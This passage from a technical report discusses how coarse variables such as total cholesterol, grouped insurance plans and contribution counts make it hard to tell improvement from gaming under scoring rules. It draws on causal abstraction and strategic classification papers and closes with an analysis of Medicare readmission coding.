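where pa stands for the values of the coarse variable's direct causes. An intervention on the coarse variable becomes a lottery over detailed interventions, and the odds are those already found among people with the same direct causes. (If hidden common causes are present, the formula takes account of them too.) The coarse model treats the lost detail as one more unmodelled factor. Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that other lotteries are possible.

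Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. A claim has a .9 chance of being approved under plan 1 or plan 3, and a .1 chance under plan 2. A data scientist groups plans 1 and 2 as "cheap" and calls plan 3 "expensive". The companies sell the plans in these proportions.

| | Plan 1 (cheap) | Plan 2 (cheap) | Plan 3 (expensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | .4 | .1 | .5 |
| Company 2 | .1 | .4 | .5 |

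At Company 1, four in five cheap plans are plan 1, so the approval rate after an intervention that sets the plan to "cheap" is

.8 × .9 + .2 × .1 = .74

At Company 2 the proportions are reversed, and the rate is .2 × .9 + .8 × .1 = .26. No individual customer's chance equals either company's rate. The set-up gives each company half of the customers, so the combined rate should be .5. The paper reports .596 because it weights the companies by .7 and .3 at that point.

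In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model, the company still helps predict approval after we know that the plan is cheap, because it indicates which cheap plan the customer probably has. The coarse causal graph therefore needs an extra arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows and prove that the resulting graph captures all the constraints on the coarse variables. An analyst can then apply standard methods to this graph to learn which coarse effects can be estimated from the data.

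They test the extra arrows on coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit influences the image, the image determines a colour label, and the coarse model keeps only whether the image is light or dark. A neural network trained with the ordinary coarse graph failed to learn the effect of shade on the label, however many samples it had. With the extra arrow, the error fell as the sample grew and was lower than that of a network trained on the full images. The second task was to generate images showing the effects of changing the digit. The new method could do this with a one-bit summary of each image, while an earlier method failed with one bit but did fairly well with a 16-dimensional summary. Both experiments take the mix from the training data, so although they show that a network can learn a mix, they don't establish that the mix will last.

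Tsao and colleagues more strictly require an intervention on an aggregate to cut its components off from their earlier causes, though they accept that there may be exceptions. Under this condition, a customer's company could not influence which cheap plan she received. If a lottery gave each cheap plan an equal chance, the approval rate would be .5 at both companies. That figure applies when an authority assigns cheap plans by lot, while Xia and Bareinboim's figures apply when a customer asks her own company for a cheap plan.

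### Which mix does a study measure?

An analyst who estimates the effect of an aggregate may not know which mix of its components the estimate reflects. Tsao and colleagues show this for instrumental variables, the method behind Mendelian randomisation. Economists also use this method, with instruments other than genetic variants, when hidden common causes might mislead them. For example, Angrist and Krueger (1991) used people's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of education on wages.

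With one instrument and linear effects, the estimate is again the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the treatment. Suppose that the treatment is an aggregate and that the instrument raises component j by δ_j. With the weights α_j and effects β_j of the earlier sections, the standard methods all estimate

(β₁δ₁ + β₂δ₂ + …) / (α₁δ₁ + α₂δ₂ + …)

This is an average effect, and the instrument determines the mix being averaged. In the software company, suppose a difficult contribution adds two points of skill and an easy one subtracts one. (This application is not from the paper.) One researcher invites randomly chosen people to a programming workshop, which leads to three more difficult contributions and one more easy one per person. The estimated effect of a contribution is (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25 points. Another researcher sends randomly chosen people a list of spelling mistakes,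 which leads to one more difficult contribution and four more easy ones per person. The estimate is (2 − 4)/5 = −0.4 points. Both researchers have done their work properly, but neither estimate gives the effect of rewarding contributions unless the reward produces the same mix.

Tsao and colleagues call an intervention "instrument-tuned" if it changes the components in the same proportions as the instrument does. If the components' effects are not proportional to their weights, the estimate is right mainly when the intervention is instrument-tuned. They say such a match would take an extraordinary coincidence or detailed knowledge of how the instrument affects each component. In their simulation, the components had effects of 1 and 2 and the instrument moved both equally, so the method's target was 1.5, while the true effect ranged from 0 to 4. A larger sample brings the estimate closer to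 1.5, whatever the true effect is.

Researchers with two instruments can formally compare the estimates with a standard procedure called the Sargan test. In the simulations of Tsao and colleagues, the test worked well when both instruments were strongly correlated with the aggregate. When either was weak, it rarely detected that the components had different effects, at least with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Agreement between instruments also doesn't by itself show that the components have the same effect. Two workshops that each led to three difficult contributions for every easy one would both give an estimate of 1.25, even though difficult and easy contributions have different effects.

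### Measuring the error of a coarse model

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, ask modellers to state the mix. Along with the coarse model, a modeller has to supply an intervention kernel, which gives the probability of each detailed intervention for every coarse one. For total cholesterol, the kernel might include only a few diets with similar effects on HDL and LDL, or every diet. A kernel can also express more than a list of allowed interventions. For example, one could in principle raise the temperature of a gas by giving a single molecule an enormous speed. A list can exclude this method, but a kernel can also make some of the remaining methods more likely than others.

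The kernel lets us measure the error of a coarse model. For each coarse intervention, we pick a detailed intervention according to the kernel, work out its consequences in the detailed model and summarise them in coarse terms. We then compare the result with what the coarse model predicts. Rischel and Weichwald measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If we flip a fair coin to choose between two distributions and draw an outcome from the chosen one, the distance between them is the square root of the information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the coin flip. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. The error of the coarse model is the largest distance for any coarse intervention, including doing nothing.

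When someone simplifies a model in stages, the total error on this measure is never more than the sum of the errors at each stage. A more common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, lacks this property. Rischel and Weichwald give an example in which two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room, and a modeller removes the influence of one and then the other. The divergences for the two steps are .22 and .39, but the divergence for both together is 1.52. With their own measure, the errors are .2 and .22, and the combined error is .37.

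They expect a large error when a coarse intervention represents detailed ones with very different effects. A calculation that is not in the paper, but uses Spirtes and Scheines's first example, shows that whether the error is large depends on the kernel. In that example, a coarse model that predicts the observed heart disease rate at each cholesterol level predicts .61 at Medium.

| How the kernel realises a Medium total | Actual risk | Error of the coarse model |
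|---|---|---|
| Always high HDL and low LDL | .1 | .47 |
| Always low HDL and high LDL | .8 | .18 |
| Same proportions as in the population | .61 | 0 |

In the last row, the coarse model predicts the average perfectly, although the two realisations have risks of .1 and .8. The effect may therefore not be single even when the error is small, because the error measures only how well the model predicts the average for the stated mix.

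Other measures compare realisations one at a time. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called the causal abstraction error. It is the average discrepancy between the two models' results over many draws of a coarse intervention and a matching detailed one. If the comparison uses squared differences, positive and negative discrepancies don't cancel out. Suppose that half of all added contributions are difficult and the coarse model predicts the correct average gain of half a point. Each contribution's effect is then 1.5 points above or below the prediction, and the average squared error is 2.25.

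Méloux and colleagues tested over thirty measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a microprocessor. Each system had a coarse explanation known to be valid and some deliberately broken ones. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the valid explanations from the broken ones. In six further experiments, each with a subtle flaw, only the causal abstraction error detected all the flaws. Versions of it missed two flaws when they left out the step of disturbing the variables that the coarse model ignores and checking that nothing changes. In the hiring example, this step would mean checking that factors the company leaves out, such as study time, don't matter.

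About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but rare flaws take more to find. Méloux and colleagues show that if an explanation is wrong for a fraction p of inputs, the number of interventions needed is roughly proportional to 1/p. If one in a hundred ways of raising a score lowered the label, 30 random trials would miss all of them about 74 per cent of the time. Experimenters choose the realisations at random, whereas people who want a better score may look for the rare ones.

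### Bounds, averages and no verdict

An analyst judging a coarse variable can report the range of effects over all realisations, give the average effect for a stated mix of realisations, or decline to give a verdict. The next table applies the first two options to an applicant who adds one contribution without giving up any others. In the table, p is the share of added contributions that are difficult.

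| Equation for skill | Bounds | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 2A + B + U | +1 to +2 | 1 + p | Improvement for every applicant |
| Y = 2A − B + U | −1 to +2 | 3p − 1 | Improvement on average if p > 1/3 |

Bounds can be calculated without knowing the mix, and they settle the verdict if both ends are on the same side of zero. They are also the right output for judging one person whose route is unknown, since the average may describe nobody. However, they depend on which realisations the analyst thinks are possible. If applicants can drop difficult contributions to make room for easy ones, the lower bound falls in both rows, and even the first verdict may no longer hold. Bounds also give a very rare route as much weight as a common one.

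The average is the natural output for judging a classifier, because Miller and colleagues define incentivised improvement as an average. Stating the mix makes the verdict easier to check. The claim that rewarding contributions raises skill is hard to dispute or confirm as it stands. If the claim is that it raises skill when more than a third of the added contributions are difficult, a company knows what to count. A rough idea of the mix is often enough. If the company is confident that p lies between .4 and .7, the average gain lies between 0.2 and 1.1 points, so the company can conclude that skill improves on average without knowing p exactly.

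Declining to give a verdict is closest to Hernán and Taubman's position on obesity. It is the honest answer if the bounds include both signs and nobody has a reliable estimate of the mix. But the company may well take this as permission to keep its rule. The analyst can reduce this danger by giving verdicts on more specific changes. For example, making a difficult contribution is improvement and making an easy one is gaming, even if "making a contribution" has no verdict.

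### How a rule changes its own mix

Averages have a further problem when people respond to a rule. A rule that rewards a coarse variable gives the same credit for every realisation, as the cholesterol discount does, so the mix tends to move towards whichever is easiest to achieve. None of the papers above makes this argument, though some come close. The breastfeeding example shows that a mix can change when people no longer choose the treatment themselves. Tsao and colleagues mention a manager who raises total sales by changing the range of products, and they warn that old sales data would then be of little use.

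Suppose that a difficult contribution takes ten hours and an easy one takes one hour, with the same effects on skill as before (+2 and −1). The company has records of 100 people who each spent ten extra hours on open-source work for their own reasons. Five of them made easy contributions and 95 made difficult ones. The company then announces that it will reward contributions, and 100 applicants each spend ten extra hours on them. The table shows the results for different numbers of applicants choosing easy work.

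| Applicants choosing easy work | Difficult contributions | Easy contributions | Share difficult | Change in total skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (as in the records) | 95 | 50 | 66% | +140 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 47% | +80 |
| 20 | 80 | 200 | 29% | −40 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 9% | −400 |

The company would estimate from its records that a contribution adds 140/145 ≈ 0.97 points. If half of the 100 applicants choose easy work, the whole group makes 550 contributions, and the company would expect a total gain of about 530 points, but the group's total skill would fall by 400 points. The verdict changes from improvement to harmful gaming once 17 applicants choose easy work, so it can change even if most applicants behave exactly as people did before. The mix of contributions also changes faster than the mix of people, because everyone who chooses easy work makes ten contributions instead of one.

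The company's estimate was correct for the people in its records, and neither a larger sample of them nor the extra arrow in a projected abstraction would have helped. Suppose a regulator starts to reward insurers for each cheap plan they sell, and plan 2 costs them less to provide because it rarely pays out. If Company 1 switches from selling mostly plan 1 to mostly plan 2, its approval rate for cheap plans could fall from .74 to .26, while the coarse model still gives .74. In principle, Xia and Bareinboim's formula can handle this, because it conditions on the direct causes of the coarse variable, and the regulator's rule could be one of them. But records from before the rule don't show what mix of plans the company would sell under it.

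The change can also be for the better. If taking a daily tablet that lowers LDL is easier than changing one's diet, a discount for lower total cholesterol will move people towards lowering their LDL, which helps them. A company that knows which realisation is easiest can therefore predict which way the mix will shift, even if not how far.

An old average remains usable if the people affected don't choose the realisation. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (2026) treats donor livers of different quality as versions of a transplant. Patients can't produce a worse liver to get a transplant more easily, so rewarding transplants would not change the mix in this way, although a change in the supply of organs could. The average is also fairly reliable if all realisations are about equally easy, since people then have little reason to switch. Even if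 the mix changes, the verdict holds as long as p stays above the break-even point, which is 1/3 in the hiring example.

Otherwise, someone has to measure the mix of difficult and easy contributions after the announcement, and again as people discover easier ways to earn credit. Pearl's argument for stable effects is useful here, because the effect of each kind of contribution on skill need not change when the company announces a rule, provided that a difficult contribution made for credit teaches as much as one made out of interest. A company that has already measured both effects can count the difficult contributions in a random sample of the new ones instead of running a new study of skill. If 9 per cent are difficult, each contribution lowers skill by about 0.73 points on average.

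## Judging actions instead of feature changes

A company that samples contributions and counts the difficult ones is judging what applicants did rather than their total. Several papers build their models this way from the start. In these models, a person chooses among activities, the activities change her features, and the verdict applies to the activity. There is then no need for a verdict on "lowering utilisation", because repaying debt and asking for a higher credit limit are separate activities. The applications to open-source contributions below are not in these papers.

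### Which activities a scoring rule can reward

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give a person a budget of B units of effort to divide among m activities. Write x_j for the effort she puts into activity j. The list (x_1, …, x_m) is her effort profile. The evaluator sees only her features, which have the values

F_i = f_i(α_1i·x_1 + … + α_mi·x_m)

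The nonnegative number α_ji measures how much a unit of activity j contributes to feature i. Each function f_i is increasing, possibly with diminishing returns. The evaluator announces a rule that turns features into a score, and the person picks the effort profile that scores highest. The rule must be monotone, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the score and raising at least one of them always increases it.

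Different mixtures of activities can produce the same features, as in the total cholesterol example. This ambiguity does not affect the verdict here, because the evaluator judges effort rather than features. The model does not label the activities, though. The evaluator must already know which ones are worth encouraging, and Miller and colleagues point out that this is itself causal knowledge.

A student can either study for a test or cheat on it. An hour of studying adds two points to her score and an hour of cheating adds three. She can replace each hour of studying with 40 minutes of cheating, which adds the same two points, and use the other 20 minutes to raise her score further. So no monotone rule that uses only the test score will get her to study at all.

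The classroom example in the paper also has homework, which the student can copy. With the same rates, the activities compare as follows.

| Activity | Test points per hour | Homework points per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

Studying is still the slower way to raise either score. But to replace an hour of it, the student now needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If points rise in proportion to effort and the test makes up a share w of the grade, an hour adds 2 points to her grade when she studies, 3w when she cheats and 3(1 − w) when she copies. Studying is therefore her best option as long as w lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If the test counts for 80 per cent, cheating is her best option, because it adds 2.4 points an hour.

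The general result uses what Kleinberg and Raghavan call the substitutability of an activity, κ_j. This is the least total effort, on any mixture of activities, that raises every feature by at least as much as one unit of activity j does. It can't exceed 1, because an activity can always replace itself. For studying, κ is 2/3 when there is only a test and 1 when there is also homework. If κ_j is below 1, the argument about the spare 20 minutes shows that no monotone rule induces any effort on activity j. If κ_j equals 1, some linear rule (a weighted sum of the features) makes putting the whole budget into activity j a best response. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this second case using linear programming duality.

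The result extends to combinations of activities. A rule induces an effort profile if no other profile scores higher, so ties count. If some monotone rule can induce a profile, a linear rule can too, and linear rules can also induce every other division of the budget among the same activities. Whether a profile can be induced doesn't depend on the budget or on how quickly returns diminish, though the weights that induce it do.

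Suppose that at the software company a difficult contribution takes ten hours and an easy one takes one. Six minutes of easy work then adds as much to the count as an hour of difficult work, so κ for difficult work is 0.1. No monotone rule that uses only the count can induce applicants who care only about their score to make difficult contributions. Now suppose the company also records lines of tested code, and that an hour of difficult work produces ten lines while correcting spelling produces none. Then κ rises to 1. If score rises in proportion to both features, an hour of difficult work raises it more than an hour of easy work when each line adds more than 0.09 times as much to the score as each contribution.

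### Actions with unseen side effects

The activities in the classroom change only features that the teacher can see. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) adds features that the evaluator can't see, and a label. An action a moves a person's features from x to x + Ma. Each column of the matrix M gives the effect of one unit of one kind of action on every feature, seen or unseen. The label is a weighted sum of all the resulting features, plus noise.

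In their example, a car insurer can see whether a customer has a motorcycle licence and whether she owns a car, but not how defensively she drives. Safety, meaning low expected accident costs, depends on the licence and on defensive driving, with equal weights. Owning a car does not itself affect safety.

| Action | Owns a car | Has a motorcycle licence | Defensive driving (unseen) | Change in safety |
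|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a new car | +1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Learning to ride a motorcycle | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

In this story, people who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it. People who learn to ride a motorcycle get better at predicting what motorcyclists will do, but they also become thrill-seekers. So rewarding the non-causal feature, having a new car, makes customers safer, while rewarding the causal one, knowing how to ride a motorcycle, makes them more dangerous. It would therefore be wrong here to classify changes to the causal feature as improvement and changes to the non-causal feature as gaming.

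The motorcycle licence poses a different problem from ambiguous manipulation, because it isn't a coarse variable. If we treat the licence as Pearl treats obesity, recklessness is a side effect of getting it, not an effect of having it. That seems right as an account of what licences do, but the insurer is paying people to get licences, so it needs to know everything that follows from getting one.

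The same matrix can also represent ambiguity, since two of its columns may raise the same feature. Suppose some customers put a parent's car in their own name, which makes them owners and changes nothing else. "Becoming a car owner" then raises safety by 2 or by 0, depending on which action the customer took, while each action has a single effect on safety.

### Improvement through a non-causal feature

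Miller and colleagues don't model activities separately. In their framework, the cost function determines what people do, and one worked example shows how much depends on it. The equations are

X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y, Z := Y + U_Z

so X causes the label Y, and Y causes Z. The classifier uses only Z. If a_X and a_Z are the changes a person makes in the two features, her cost is

½(C₁₁·a_X² + 2C₁₂·a_X·a_Z + C₂₂·a_Z²)

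where the coefficients form a positive definite matrix with determinant 1. For the result in the paper to hold, the prediction has to rise by one for each unit of Z. Setting the derivatives of prediction minus cost to zero gives two equations:

C₁₁·a_X + C₁₂·a_Z = 0 and C₁₂·a_X + C₂₂·a_Z = 1

Their solution is a_X = −C₁₂ and a_Z = C₁₁. Changing Z does not affect the label, and each unit increase in X raises it by one, so the improvement I(f) is −C₁₂. This is positive when C₁₂ is negative, that is, when raising X and Z together costs less than raising each separately. In that case, a classifier can incentivise improvement even if it ignores X, the only causal feature.

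Suppose C₁₁ = 2, C₁₂ = −1 and C₂₂ = 1. People then raise X by one and Z by two, and the label rises by one. If C₁₂ is 1 instead, people lower X by one and the label falls, even though the classifier and the causal graph are the same.

The model of Shavit and colleagues offers one possible explanation for the low cost of the joint change, though neither paper makes this connection. They assume that effort e on an activity costs e²/2. Suppose that each unit of effort spent studying raises both X and Z by one, while each unit spent polishing a CV raises only Z, by one. The minimum cost of any pair of changes in X and Z is then exactly the one given by the cost function with C₁₂ = −1. In response to the classifier, people put one unit of effort into each activity. The studying accounts for the whole rise in the label, and the polishing is gaming.

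But a different pair of activities gives the same cost function. One raises X by 0.71 per unit of effort and leaves Z unchanged, and the other raises X by 0.71 and Z by 1.41 (exactly 1/√2 and √2). People now put 1.41 units of effort into the second activity and none into the first. Again X rises by one, Z by two and the label by one, but this time everything people do raises the label. The data, the causal graph, the cost of every feature change and I(f) are the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether half of the effort is gaming, and an evaluator could learn that only by finding out what people do, which is a strong argument for judging actions.

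### When available actions settle the direction of causation

So far the causal graph has been a fixed fact about the world, with actions added to it. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, argue that for some variables even the direction of the arrow depends on which actions are available. Their example has four variables with

Y₁ = X₁ and X₂ = Y₂

where X₁ causes Y₁, and Y₂ causes X₂. The question is how the average of the X variables, X̄, relates to the average of the Y variables, Ȳ.

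In hiring, for example, let the X variables be contributions in two programming languages and the Y variables be skill in them. People learn the first language by contributing, while in the second they contribute as much as their skill allows. An applicant who makes two more contributions in the first language raises both averages, X̄ and Ȳ, by one. If she makes them in the second, X̄ rises by one and Ȳ doesn't change. A course that directly raises skill in the first language raises only Ȳ, but a course in the second also raises X̄, because greater skill leads to more contributions.

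Someone who could act only on the first language would conclude that average contributions cause average skill, while someone who could act only on the second would conclude the opposite, both from sound experiments. In the original hiring example, the verdict on gaming depended on the direction of the causal arrow. With the two averages, a company can settle that direction only by saying which actions it has in mind, not by studying the system further.

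Janzing and Garrido Mejia turn this into a definition. Given a set of elementary actions, X causes Y if every action in the set either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or preserves X and changes the relation. Their example is a hutch of rabbits, in which food per rabbit is the total food eaten divided by the number of rabbits. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits raises the total and leaves the amount per rabbit unchanged, while an appetiser raises both, so food per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, adding rabbits lowers the amount per rabbit and leaves the total unchanged, while providing more food raises both, so the total causes food per rabbit.

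Under this definition, whether an action counts as an intervention on X depends on which other actions are in the set. Janzing and Garrido Mejia concede that this may be worrisome, and that many everyday cases fall into a grey zone. They accept it because the usual definition is circular. It defines an intervention on X as an action that affects only X and whatever X causes, which presupposes the causal structure that interventions should reveal.

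*What is causal about causal models and representations?* shows that if we use a model's own notion of intervention to decide which actions count as interventions, every causal model that fits the observational data also passes as valid for interventions. This circularity would let a company protect the learning model by deciding that a contribution which taught the applicant nothing wasn't a real intervention on contributions. The paper proves that four requirements on how to interpret actions as interventions, each appealing on its own, together force this circularity, and it offers five interpretations that avoid it.

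We may not need the arrow between the averages to judge gaming. If a company knows what each available action does to the prediction and to the label, it can judge every action without deciding whether average contributions cause average skill. It needs the arrow only if it wants to state its findings in terms of the averages.

### Stating what may change when a total changes

Many people do want to talk about totals, and Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, provide a notation that forces them to be specific. A standard causal model can't contain total cholesterol alongside its components, because it would allow someone to set them all at once to values that don't add up. Beckers and colleagues add a constraint,

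TOT = HDL + LDL + VLDL

where VLDL is very low-density lipoprotein cholesterol, which contributes to the total as well. The constraint holds under every intervention.

Suppose a patient has 50 mg/dL of HDL, 110 of LDL and 20 of VLDL cholesterol, for a total of 180. Diet determines each component through a causal equation. If we set the total to 200 and leave those equations in place, the components still add up to 180, so the model has no solution. We must disconnect at least one component from its causal equation so that the constraint can determine its value. If we disconnect LDL, it rises to 130 and the others stay the same. If we disconnect HDL instead, it rises to 70. If we disconnect all three, they can take any values that add up to 200, which Beckers and colleagues identify as an ambiguous intervention in the sense of Spirtes and Scheines.

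The other illustration is a point on a plane. We can change its horizontal position by sliding it sideways, which keeps its height fixed, by moving it along the line from the origin, which keeps its angle fixed, or by rotating it about the origin, which keeps its distance from the origin fixed. The notation distinguishes all three.

In the hiring example with Y = 2A − B + U, disconnecting only difficult contributions (A) or only easy ones (B) gives the familiar effects of +2 and −1. If we disconnect both, then under the logic a claim about the result is true only if it holds in every solution, so "skill rises" is not true. It isn't true for Y = 2A + B + U either, unless the modeller adds a constraint that limits trading difficult contributions for easy ones.

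This usefully makes a hidden choice explicit, but it doesn't help anyone make the choice. A statement that LDL may change and HDL may not is still about features. It doesn't specify whether the patient took a statin or changed her diet, and those could have different effects on everything else.

### Dropping the split without looking at actions

There is also a way to avoid sorting features into causal and non-causal ones that requires no knowledge of actions. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes that the chance of a positive label among people with given features stays the same after people adapt. Someone who moves to new features acquires the chance that people with those features had before. In symbols, this chance is

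P(Y = 1 | X = x) = g(w·x)

where w·x is a weighted sum of the features with no negative weights, and g never decreases. The cost of raising each feature is proportional to the size of the rise, and the costs add up across features. Under these assumptions, a person who adapts raises only the feature that gives the most score for its cost, and stops as soon as she qualifies.

Because adapting never lowers a feature and no weight is negative, it can never lower a person's chance of a positive label. These assumptions therefore rule out harmful gaming. Ordinary gaming is still possible, but it is a matter of degree, because a person may qualify while her chance of a positive label hardly changes.

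The assumption is very strong. Its equivalent for a numerical label holds in the learning model of the hiring example but not in the signalling model, and it also fails when the mix of easy and difficult work in the count changes. The modeller no longer has to say which features are causal, but only because the model treats every feature with a positive weight as causal.

The paper's experiments can't confirm the assumption either, because they simulate people's responses and sample the labels from an estimate of the assumed relationship. On one set of income data, 2,640 simulated people changed their features in response to the new classifier, and 2,310 of them improved. The conclusion leaves causal models that separate improvement from gaming to future work.

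### Is studying one activity?

Judging actions works only if we can describe them finely enough. The education researcher Daniel Koretz, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, distinguishes seven types of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope that teachers will work harder, work more effectively and teach more, but not that they will coach or cheat. The remaining two types are reallocation and alignment. "Preparing for the test" is therefore too coarse a description to judge, as is "lowering total cholesterol".

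"Studying" is no better. Suppose that an hour of working through the material still adds two points to both the test and the homework, but an hour of memorising old questions adds 2.5 points to both and teaches nothing. Then 48 minutes of memorising raises the scores as much as an hour of real work, so κ for real work is 0.8 and no monotone rule that uses these two scores can induce real work. A teacher who called both activities studying would think she had solved the problem, since she had balanced the weights and the cheating had stopped.

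Adding an activity to the list gives people more ways to replace the others, so it can lower κ but never raise it. A finding that no rule can induce some activity therefore still holds when new activities are added, while a finding that a rule does induce it holds only until someone thinks of a substitute that takes less effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan don't discuss this asymmetry in their result.

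A defender of the proposal can reply that what a person did is always specific, like the questions a student worked through on Tuesday evening. As with the realisations of a coarse variable, this lets us judge a single act after the fact, but not rules and advice, because they have to cover kinds of action.

Even so, moving from features to actions often helps, because people can split an activity into parts that have different effects, which they can't do with a total that has already been added up.

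Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a related limit. The hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so she can't exercise more without doing less of something else. "Studying for an extra hour" doesn't specify whether she gives up television or sleep. Her intention may not settle which activity she intervened on, because, as they point out, people don't always understand their own motives.

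### When the evaluator sees only features

A more practical objection is that evaluators usually can't see what people did. If they could, they could simply reward the actions they wanted, as Kleinberg and Raghavan remark. Kleinberg and Raghavan instead propose choosing weights that make the wanted activity the best response, so the evaluator doesn't have to observe what people do. This works if the evaluator knows every α, which they acknowledge is an assumption.

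Shavit and colleagues show how an evaluator can find the relative weights of the best rule without knowing M, or the weights that determine the label, or even how many unseen features there are. She first publishes no rule and measures the average label. Then, for each visible feature in turn, she publishes a rule that rewards only that feature and measures how much the average label changes. With d visible features this takes d + 1 rounds, which she can run all at once on separate groups. Because the model is linear, the changes she measures are proportional to the weights of the best rule.

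The insurer in the paper's example sees three features, since it also knows who drives a minivan. Minivan drivers are often careful parents, but no action in the example changes whether someone drives a minivan. Rewarding car ownership would raise safety by 2, rewarding minivans would change nothing, and rewarding a motorcycle licence would lower safety by 1. The best rule therefore rewards car ownership with weight 2 and penalises a motorcycle licence with weight 1, up to an overall scale, and the insurer can find it without learning why the rewards have these effects. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

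The method avoids the hardness result of Miller and colleagues because it uses people's responses as well as past records. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) also uses strategic responses to recover causal relationships. But responses to a rule that rewards a coarse feature reflect one particular mix of actions, so an estimate from them has the same limitation that Tsao and colleagues found for instruments in general.

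The evaluator also makes worse predictions while she experiments, and she has to wait for the outcomes. Because of this wait, Shavit and colleagues say the method is better suited to predicting short-term creditworthiness than long-term professional success. They assume, too, that new people arrive in every round.

The evaluator learns only the average effect of a rule, not whether a particular customer drives more carefully or has put her mother's car in her own name. That may be enough for setting prices, but not for accusing someone of gaming.

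It may not even be enough for a good rule. A company that sees only the number of contributions has a single weight to choose, so it can learn from the experiments only whether to reward contributions or penalise them. Suppose again that a unit of effort produces a tenth of a difficult contribution or one easy one. With the costs Shavit and colleagues assume, a reward of one point per contribution leads an applicant to make 0.01 more difficult contributions and one more easy one, and her skill falls by 0.98 points. The company would correctly conclude that it should penalise contributions, but the penalty would apply to difficult ones too. To encourage difficult contributions, it has to record something that spelling corrections don't change.

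## Measured cases where a score rose in more than one way

The contribution count is an invented example, but researchers have studied why several real scores changed in hospitals, health insurance, schools and AI testing. None of these studies uses the term "ambiguous manipulation", so the verdicts in terms of coarse variables and components are this report's own.

### Hospital readmissions

Medicare, the US public health insurance system for people aged 65 and over, pays a hospital less if too many of its patients return within 30 days of leaving. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in March 2010, and the penalties began in October 2012 for patients treated for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty was initially 1 per cent of a hospital's Medicare payments and later rose to 3 per cent.

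Sicker patients return more often wherever they are treated, so the programme adjusts for risk. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, calculate the adjusted rate for each month as

adjusted rate = long-run average rate × (observed rate / predicted rate)

The predicted rate depends on the patients' age, sex and diagnoses, as recorded in the previous year's insurance claims. The adjusted rate is a ratio, like credit utilisation, so it can fall either because the observed rate falls or because the predicted rate rises. Suppose that all three rates on the right are 20 per cent. If hospitals prevent one return in twenty, the observed and adjusted rates both fall to 19 per cent. The adjusted rate also falls to 19 per cent if just as many patients return as before but doctors record enough extra diagnoses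 to raise the predicted rate to about 21 per cent.

Suppose the label is how well patients recover after leaving hospital, and that fewer returns mean better recovery. Preventing returns is then an improvement, while recording more diagnoses for the same patients is gaming if hospitals do it to escape the penalty. But the predicted rate can also rise because patients really are sicker. If no more of them return than before, the hospitals have improved and deserve their lower adjusted rate.

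Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) attributed 63 per cent of the reported fall in readmissions to coded severity, meaning how sick patients look in the records based on the diagnoses hospitals code. The data covered 6,302,389 admissions between 2008 and 2014, at 3,259 hospitals subject to the programme and 1,115 that were not. The number of secondary diagnoses (conditions other than the main reason for admission) rose by 39 per cent at hospitals subject to the programme and by 20 per cent at the others. These figures come from *Hospital readmission reduction*, the University of Michigan's summary of its own researchers' study.

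Coding rose fastest where hospitals had a reason to raise it, which looks like gaming. But the researchers said it was hard to know how much of the increase came from efforts to game the system and how much from sicker patients. One of them, Andrew Ryan, added that hospitals may have recorded too few diagnoses before the programme rather than too many after it.

Ody and colleagues found a more mundane explanation in a change to Medicare's electronic claims form. Until 2011, the form had room for only nine or ten diagnoses. Medicare encouraged hospitals to adopt a new version with room for 25 by January 2011, after the law was passed but before the first penalties. In November 2010, 81 per cent of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later only 15 per cent did, and 70 per cent listed eleven or more. Patients with the three penalised conditions at hospitals subject to the programme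 tended to have more diagnoses to begin with, so the longer form raised their predicted risk more than other patients'. Recorded diagnoses could therefore have risen faster at these hospitals even if none of them was trying to avoid a penalty.

To remove the effect of the form, Ody and colleagues recalculated each patient's risk from only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. The table shows how quickly the adjusted rate changed under each method, in percentage points per year.

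| Period | All diagnoses | First nine only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law (January 2007 to March 2010) | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Between the law and the penalties (April 2010 to September 2012) | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| After the penalties began (October 2012 to November 2014) | −0.44 | −0.56 |

With all diagnoses, the decline sped up by 1.04 points a year after the law passed. With only the first nine, it sped up by 0.54 points, 48 per cent less. Over the 30 months before the penalties began, the smaller figure still adds up to a fall of 1.35 points beyond the earlier trend. But Ody and colleagues found similar declines for conditions and hospitals that the programme did not cover, after adjusting for their lower starting rates. They conclude that the programme either had no effect on readmissions or reduced them across the whole system by about half as much as earlier studies suggested.

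About half of the apparent response to the law was neither gaming nor improvement. Both of those are adaptations to a score, but hospitals filled in more lines because the form had more lines. An analyst who split the adjusted rate only into returns and coded severity would probably have called the coded severity part gaming. Coded severity is a coarse variable that can rise because patients are sicker, hospitals code more aggressively or the form is longer.

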